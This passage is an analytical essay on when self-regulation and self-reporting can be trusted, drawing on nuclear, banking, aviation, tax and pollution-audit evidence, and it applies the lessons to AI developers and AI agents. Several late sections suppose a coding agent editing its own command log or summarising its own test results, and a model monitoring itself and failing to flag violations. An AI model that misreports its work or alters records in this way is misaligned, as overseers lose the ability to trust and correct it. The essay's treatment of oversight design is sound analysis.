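In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel tracked US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones improved their compliance after committing to self-regulation. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

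Both findings can hold because surveillance and threats put pressure on firms at different times. Surveillance continues after a firm makes a promise, so breaking it is risky. A threat comes before the promise and gives a firm in trouble a reason to make one, whether or not it means to keep it. Short and Toffel emphasize motivation. They argue that firms regulate themselves partly because they think they ought to, and that different enforcement tools can strengthen or undermine this motivation. Under either explanation, the result qualifies their earlier finding that facilities disclosed more violations after recent enforcement, because threats may increase the number of promises while making them less reliable.

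Monitoring competitors probably matters because of free riding. A firm that spends money on compliance is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, unless someone monitors the rivals too.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. They may have lacked the money, staff or management to do it, or they may have promised only to placate the regulator. This fits a much smaller study by Nash and Howard, cited by King and Lenox. Across its 16 facilities, Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had an environmental programme. Struggling organisations are the ones regulators most need to reform, but Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a poor way to do so and can't replace ordinary enforcement.

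Responsible Care acquired an outside check in 2002, when the association began to require third-party certification. King describes this change in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, and adds that the industry changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining and helping firms that fell short. King says the study with Lenox helped prompt these reforms. King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak later found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals. Other work found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about the industry.

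The first of these findings is encouraging, but it concerns a programme that was acquiring the checks it had lacked, so it is not evidence that the earlier version worked. It also does not separate the effect of certification from that of new leadership or other changes. The share prices are weak evidence about pollution, because investors would also have gained if the programme had calmed the public without making any plant cleaner.

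### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The most favourable case for self-regulation is nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for their plants and inspect them. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits INPO with transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the risk operators shared, since each knew after Three Mile Island that an accident at another company's plant could ruin its own business.

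INPO's inspections are far more demanding than a form signed by a chief executive. As the Deepwater Horizon commission described them in 2011, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for at least 18 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

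Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged more to insure badly rated plants. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

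The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant down, stood behind INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Events at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, show why it mattered. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote increasingly sharp letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns then led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied most of the knowledge, but it could not force a change until the NRC acted.

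| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 competing firms | 26 utilities, with less competition between them |
| Who judges a member | The member itself | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | Every chief executive, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC |
| Cost of a bad result | Mild pressure from peers | Pressure from peers, higher premiums and possible closure |

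King and Lenox concluded from the contrast that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". INPO is very well informed, but it is not an outsider, because utilities fund it, their executives sit on its board, and many of its inspectors will return to jobs in the industry. People with the same training may also overlook the same hazards. The NRC and the insurer compensate for these weaknesses because they also inspect plants and can act on what INPO finds.

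The differences in the table all occur together, so it is difficult to say which matters most. Nuclear safety has improved greatly. According to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), written for a federal commission on nuclear policy, the average radiation dose among exposed workers at nuclear plants fell by more than 90% after the accident. Serious lapses continued, including a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. It is difficult to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal oversight changed over the same period. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews, which can show how INPO put pressure on managers but not what would have happened without it.

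INPO's secrecy makes this even harder. INPO argues that plant staff speak freely to its inspectors only because its reports are confidential, and it fought a nine-year court case against the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to keep them private. In 1985, a review that the utilities had commissioned from their own leaders recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. The NRC can read INPO's assessments and compare them with its own inspections, but people who live near a plant cannot.

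## What happens when a regulator relies on a firm's own risk checks?

Meta-regulation, in which the state oversees firms' own controls, relies on private checking much more than the NRC relies on INPO. The regulator hopes to use a firm's knowledge without deferring to its interests.

### Why oversee the controls?

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued for this approach after interviewing executives at 50 multinational companies. His first premise is that a firm can find out more about itself than the state can. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors can also set traps that officials legally cannot. One quality manager suspected that laboratory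 staff who measured a sample at 80% strength would assume an error and write down 100%, so the manager periodically slipped in weak samples to see whether anyone reported them.

The second premise is that general rules fit individual firms badly and change slowly. Health officials wanted Australian meat packers to wash their floors often, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers carried knives. An industry-wide rule has to settle such conflicts for every plant at once. If each company writes its own rules, one plant can find a compromise without setting a precedent for the others.

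These premises show that firms are more capable of checking themselves, but Braithwaite adds that they are "not necessarily more willing". Voluntary programmes stop violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing, but companies commonly ignore the rest. This fits Responsible Care's record, which is better on accidents than on pollution.

So the state has to make companies willing to police themselves. In Braithwaite's model, each company writes rules for its own hazards, and an agency approves them or sends them back. The company pays for an internal inspection group, and government inspectors check whether that group is independent and tough, partly by counting the violators it has disciplined. Breaking the company's own rules becomes an offence. If managers overrule the head of compliance, that person must tell the agency or face prosecution. This duty matters because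 the people who know most about a problem work for the people who would prefer not to fix it.

Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of this proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which also describes an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up only if the firm does not respond. The higher levels are warnings, civil penalties, prosecution and finally loss of the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base, but only if firms believe the regulator would go to the top. Christine Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) added that, as well as the regulator, employees, customers and neighbours should be able to challenge a firm's controls. These groups may notice harms that a compliance department has learned to overlook.

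Coglianese and Lazer (2003) asked in *Management-Based Regulation* when this approach is better than the alternatives. A regulator can prescribe equipment, which works best when firms are alike, or limit the harm, which works if the regulator can measure it cheaply. When firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, requiring firms to plan may be the best option left.

US meat inspectors, for example, traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal most microbes. Since 1996, the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point where they can control it, monitor those limits, and record what they do when a limit is not met. The plants choose the limits, but inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

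Other schemes check much less. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify them. But it did not require firms to carry out the plans, and it kept the plans confidential. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms probably won't implement costly plans unless the regulator can make them. The approach is most attractive where results are hard to measure, which also makes it hard for the regulator to tell whether a plan has worked.

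### Controls that exist on paper

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, developed this worry in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot judge the quality of medical care or teaching directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling quality. The organisation then reshapes its work to produce records that auditors can check. An audit can therefore reassure the public even though nobody has examined the quality of the service itself. The London startup's approval records could have reassured its auditor in the same way.

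The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar process in American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, written policies and equal opportunity offices. Edelman called these structures symbolic because they show attention to the law whether or not they change how managers treat people. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues studied federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment. Employers had, in effect, helped to define compliance. Judges deferred most when they had to rule on features of the employer that they could not observe directly.

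Defenders of meta-regulation accept much of this. Braithwaite's audit of discipline records and Parker's outside challengers are both meant to prevent empty compliance, although a firm could satisfy the audit by punishing junior staff for trivial offences. A better reply is that some schemes have changed results as well as paperwork. Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 US manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases fell further in the 14 states that required pollution planning, but the firms reported those releases themselves. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that such schemes can help but are unlikely to produce results reliable enough for a society to depend on.

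### Banks that grade their own loans

Banking offers an unusually good test, because a bank's estimate of risk eventually meets a fact. Either the borrower repays or it doesn't.

A regulator requires a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the first international agreement on these rules, Basel I, nearly all corporate loans needed the same capital, however safe the borrower. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models once a supervisor had approved them. The central input is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within a year. A formula turns this into a risk weight, and

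capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%

If a bank estimates that a borrower has a 0.38% probability of default, an unsecured €100 loan to that borrower has a risk weight of about 65% and requires about €5.20 of capital. Raising the estimate to 0.49% increases the requirement to about €5.85. A cautious estimate therefore costs the bank money, while losses from an optimistic one may not appear for years.

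Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records from 2008 to 2012 to see how this affected the estimates. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the model-based approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model. The banks also reported default probabilities for loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital. Many firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but only the bank whose estimate affected its capital had a reason to understate it.

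For the same firm in the same year, banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when required capital depended on them. Across the loans under the new, model-based system, actual defaults exceeded the banks' estimates in each of the five years. For the other loans, the estimates were close to actual defaults in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession alone cannot easily explain the difference, since it affected both groups and the gap persisted into the recovery. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

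The error was largest for the loans that banks called safest:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

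Some of this pattern would appear even if the banks were honest. If estimates contain random errors, the lowest ones will include many that are low by mistake. But random errors should also make the highest estimates too high on average, and these were too low. The pattern also matches the banks' incentive, since the risk weight rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on apparently safe loans.

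Interest rates suggest that the banks were misleading their supervisors rather than themselves. In the small part of the sample where Behn and colleagues could work out the rates, banks charged an average of 8.8% on model-based loans and 7.9% on the others. Rates were also higher on model-based loans when comparing loans to the same firm in the same period. The banks seem to have charged for a risk that their reports left out, although interest rates also depend on other things, such as how much competition a lender faces.

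### How a measure bends

Behn and colleagues found that the risk estimate for a loan already on a bank's books did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. Simple cheating would have lowered these estimates as soon as the new rules applied. But for model-based loans that banks made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans from the year before.

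This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once someone uses it as a target. Suppose a bank can build five defensible models, whose estimates of a borrower's chance of default range from 0.8% to 1.2%. If the bank only wants to lend well, it will choose the model that predicts best. But if the capital it must hold depends on the estimate, it has a reason to prefer the model with the lowest one, and it can defend that choice to a supervisor without lying. A loan officer who has heard worrying gossip about a borrower may likewise see less reason to record it. The estimates become biased through many small choices, none of which looks like fraud.

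The models used to set capital were also slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well, which is what AUROC measures, but their risk estimates were too low overall. A supervisor who tested only the ranking would have approved the models that understated risk the most.

The American evidence comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks each fund a share of one loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) collected risk estimates from 15 very large banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each estimate with the median for the same loan at the same time. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The gap between the estimates of a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value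 of a typical loan by 33%.

Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital hold less of it because they sincerely see less danger. They controlled for each bank's fixed characteristics, which should include a lasting taste for risk, and the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained. The link was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information with which to dispute an estimate. Low-capital banks' estimates were also a weaker guide to the interest rates on loans those banks had arranged, as one would expect if the banks set prices using different figures from those they reported.

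Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk most for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that they understated it most for risky ones. Both studies explain their results by the same curve, which makes the explanation less convincing. Part of the disagreement may come from whether understatement is measured proportionally or in percentage points. Cutting an estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% halves it but lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, whereas cutting one from 10% to 9% is only a 10% reduction but a full percentage point. Plosser and Santos also did not compare the estimates with defaults, so their study shows that some banks reported less risk than others but not which banks were right.

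That limit matters for regulators who check banks by comparing them with each other. Plosser and Santos point out that a bank might report what it expects other banks to report. The estimates would converge without becoming more accurate, and the comparison would look reassuring. They also note that banks faced no specified penalty for a model that performed badly, and suggest applying Kaplow and Shavell's rule that a false report should leave a bank worse off than an honest one.

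### What closer supervision changed

In 2016, the European Central Bank began a review of the models at 65 large banks. Its staff carried out 200 on-site investigations, made more than 5,000 findings and ordered corrections. The review raised the risk-weighted value of the assets concerned by 12%, or about €275 billion (ECB, 2021). Outside inspection can therefore correct biased self-assessment, but it takes a lot of work, because the regulator had to examine in detail the models that were meant to save it from judging each loan.

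Estimates now look more cautious. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, studied loans by EU banks to small and medium-sized companies, using data that the European Banking Authority collected between 2017 and 2024. On average, the estimated probability of default was 1.5 times the actual default rate. But the ratio varied widely between banks, which matters because one bank's spare capital cannot cover another's losses. It was about 1.7 at the median bank and about 0.5 at the 10th percentile, meaning that about twice as many borrowers defaulted there as the bank had estimated.

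It is hard to say which banks have failed the test. Suppose a bank gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default, and 20 default instead of the expected 10. If defaults were independent, the chance of at least that many would be well under 1%, and the bank's estimate would look clearly too low. But companies tend to fail together in a recession, so one bad year is weaker evidence against the estimate. Using a test that assumes independence, Casellina and colleagues judged the estimates too low for 16.7% of lending. The figure fell to about 3% when they allowed for defaults that cluster and persist from year to year.

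In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion, but they also favour simpler rules. One is a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital for a bank's total assets regardless of how risky the bank thinks they are. This ignores useful information, and on its own it would encourage banks to hold riskier assets, but a bank cannot lower the requirement by changing an estimate. Basel III combines the approaches, keeping the internal models but limiting how far they can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

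### Engineers who approved their employer's aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing employees had made many of the judgments the FAA relied on.

US law has long let the FAA delegate such work, because it cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. Under older arrangements, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, who dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, a broader authorisation let Boeing choose the engineers itself. They formed a unit inside the company that decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether Boeing's designs met the agency's rules. Boeing managers supervised the engineers and set their pay. A few dozen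 FAA staff oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500 members. By November 2016, the FAA had handed the unit 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX complied.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority released in September 2020, found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary, the committee documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the MAX safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

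Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to unexpected MCAS activation within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. But according to the committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about this and did not tell the FAA, though no rule clearly required them to. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

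Braithwaite's reporting duty was meant to prevent this situation. The system failed after someone with the right knowledge had noticed the problem and objected, because the objection then depended on the goodwill of the company that would have to pay for a redesign.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found, as Power might have predicted, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the people involved did not share information well. Adding more sign-offs to the process would not necessarily have given the agency the knowledge it lacked.

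Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for such a unit and assign them an agency adviser. The act bans managers from interfering with the unit's members and protects the members' right to speak to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

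The act kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent. The act's expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect its members' salaries and layoff rankings. The panel also found a gap between what senior management said about safety and what other employees experienced.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that held it in place. The failure was in manufacturing, not in design approval. The FAA, rather than Boeing, had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX since 2019, but it certified this aircraft without discovering that the bolts were missing. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with Boeing and the FAA alternating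 weeks. This lets the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors, and frees some of its staff to watch the production line.

### AI developers that assess their own models

The main rules for the most capable AI models are close to Braithwaite's design. The developer writes a safety plan, tests its model against that plan and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators can punish a developer for departing from the plan, but they rarely decide in advance whether a model is safe enough to release.

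The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that signs it commits to writing a safety framework, setting its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable.

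The code also requires the developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. The developer may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The developer still selects the evaluators, which is one of the powers that weakened the Boeing arrangement. But the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself and allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

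California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires less outside checking. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require outside evaluators, so a developer could meet this disclosure duty by reporting that it used none. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

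The California act relies on other ways of discovering a false assurance. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act bans materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. This protection is weaker than Braithwaite's proposal, which would have required a compliance director to report being overruled by managers.

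California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties. In Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, both the sanction and the chance of detection may be low. Bad publicity could cost a developer far more than the fine, but only if someone discovers the violation.

AI regulators also lack the bank supervisor's best evidence. Thousands of borrowers default each year, so a supervisor can eventually compare a bank's estimates with what happened. AI catastrophes have so far been too rare to check a developer's estimate this way, and a year without one is weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. Outsiders can still repeat a developer's tests, look for dangerous abilities that it missed, and check whether its safeguards stop people trying to get around them. The EU code requires such outside evaluation in many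 cases, while the California act lets the developer decide whether to have it.

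## What makes a checked self-report honest?

An income tax return is a self-report, and a tax authority can find out how honest these reports are by auditing people at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment of this kind in Denmark, with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly checked the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people from both halves, warning them of a possible or certain audit. The recipients therefore knew when they filed their next return that it might or would be audited.

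### Income that somebody else also reports

Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid to whom. The auditors found that people understated this income by well under 1%. They left out roughly 40% of the income for which the authority had only their word, such as most self-employment earnings. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on the income reported by employers and banks, almost all of which people already declared.

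Taxpayers report wages honestly mostly because they are unable to cheat, rather than because they are unwilling to. If an employee leaves out half a salary, the return contradicts the employer's figure, and a computer can spot the difference. The probability of being caught, p in Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, is therefore close to 1 for wages, even though the chance of a full audit is small. For a plumber's cash jobs, it can be close to zero. The same person may therefore report one line of a return honestly and another dishonestly. Kleven and colleagues found that 44.9% of self-employed Danes evaded some tax, even though Danes are unusually willing to pay it.

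American figures show the same pattern in more detail. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that people fail to report about 1% of income when the payer both reports it and withholds tax, 7% when the payer only reports it, 19% when there is partial reporting, and 63% when there is little or none.

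Neither country assigned these records at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people. Someone who wants to evade tax may choose a cash trade. The Danish letters avoid this problem because they were sent at random, but they test the threat of inspection, not the effect of an independent record. Still, the gap between under 1% and 40% is large enough that the records could explain much of it.

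A record protects against false reports only if the person reporting doesn't control it. Owners of many American private businesses receive a form stating their share of the profits. The business fills in this form, so an owner who runs the business may control what looks like a third party's report. If the computer a coding agent works on logs every command automatically, the log resembles an employer's report. But if the agent can edit the log, or writes a summary of its own test results, the overseer has to trust the agent. Developers can therefore make a model's self-reports more reliable without changing the model, by keeping a record that the model cannot alter.

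### Auditors who worked for the polluter

No such record exists for many violations, so someone has to go and look. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimney, and sends its readings to the state's pollution regulator.

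On paper, the rules are strict. An audit team must have members with degrees in chemistry, biology and two kinds of engineering. It may audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can bar auditors who file false reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

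With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. A random half stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose its auditor or dismiss one it disliked.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed.
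- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not when or where they would happen. The median one came ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

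At the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, with 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants fell in that range, and 59% exceeded the limit. If plants had been running their equipment just well enough to comply, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster just under the limit.

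Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that by about 80%:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |
| Implied miss rate | about 65% | about 14% |

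The miss rates in the last row are the third row divided by the first. They are probably a little low, because in the third row an auditor who wrongly reports a violation cancels out one who misses a violation.

Some of the "false" readings may have been true when the auditor took them, because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a backcheck would come, and some may have cleaned up for the day. This can't explain much of the result, because plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates and had more reason to clean up, yet their auditors reported far more violations.

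### The same people, under two systems

The reform seems to have done more than attract better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The estimate that also accounts for backchecks still favours the reform, but it is less certain because backchecks covered far fewer readings. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 12% of the time.

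These firms had the same training and equipment at both kinds of plant. Under the old system they could find violations but did not report them, so more training would have wasted money.

The plants also polluted less under the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the old system, with nearly all the improvement in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to believe the uncapped readings were real.

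The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so they kept polluting as before. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was above ten times the limit.

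A second experiment among the same plants supports this reading. A report for the project's funder, also called *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes doubling government inspections from two to four a year. The extra inspections led to more citations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. The researchers suggest that an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

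Backchecks can correct false reports, but under the reform plants could still avoid this check by not filing an audit. In both systems, around 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the evidence suggests that in the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file.

### What made the auditors independent?

The old auditors were outsiders by any ordinary definition. They belonged to separate companies, held state certificates and had to rotate. None of this made them independent, because the plant chose them and paid them, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. An AI developer that selects its own evaluators, as the EU code allows, has similar power over them. (Using a related model as the auditor removes the fee but raises the separate problem of correlated errors.)

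The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Knowing this would be useful, since some of the changes are much cheaper than others. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, a lenient auditor still gets more business, even if the fee comes from a central pool. And if nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

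Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the pay made reports more honest, though something else that affected only the reformed group could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a surprise backcheck at one of their clients in that system, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra income in both but reported more honestly only where the new rules applied.

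Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of about $7,300, with strong caveats about both numbers. They also warn that the effect could fade over a longer period if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Can someone close to a client be impartial?

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that an accountant cannot be impartial about a company that hires and pays for the audit, even with the best intentions. In their view, most biased auditors are sincere. They would like the client's accounts to be in order, so without noticing it they accept convenient explanations quickly and question inconvenient ones. The threat of punishment does little to correct this, because people who believe they are being fair see no reason to change. In *The Challenge of Auditor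 Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein therefore urged the US financial regulator to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and remove the conflicts of interest.

Two studies suggest that auditors judge a company's accounts more leniently when the company has hired them or they feel close to it. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* describes a study in which 139 auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that one of its business partners had. The first group was 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. No money was at stake and the client was imaginary, so the role alone seems to have shifted their judgment. In another study, summarised by Newswise, 144 experienced German auditors were given a set of accounts containing problems. The closer an auditor felt to the client,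 the smaller the correction the auditor proposed. This result is only a correlation, and auditors who are lenient anyway may get on better with clients.

The Gujarat experiment shows that such bias, if it was present, did not persist after the system changed. But the reform removed the conflict of interest and added monitoring at the same time, so both sides can cite the result. The best evidence that sanctions and rewards also matter is the jump in the second year, when tying pay to accuracy seems to have made a difference even though the plants had already gone a year without choosing or paying their auditors.

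I doubt we can learn much about sincere bias from the experiment, though, because an auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample knows the number is made up.

Financial auditors more often face questions with no single right answer, such as whether a company has set aside enough for bad debts. A second team can't check whether such an estimate is reasonable by taking another measurement, as it can with a chimney.

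An overseer can check a model's report that its tests passed by running them again. Whether a code change was safe, or within what the user had asked for, is often a matter of judgment. Backchecks, which repeat the original assessment, should work well for test results. For matters of judgment, the person or model repeating the assessment may share the first judge's bias, so it matters more who judges in the first place.

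### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a model monitors its own actions and flags those that may have broken a rule. An overseer who reviews only the flagged actions can count the false alarms, but not the violations that the model did not flag. To estimate those, the overseer has to check a random sample of unflagged actions, as the engineering colleges did with readings that auditors had reported as compliant.

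Let q be the share of unflagged actions that are violations. The chance that n random draws contain none is

(1 − q)ⁿ

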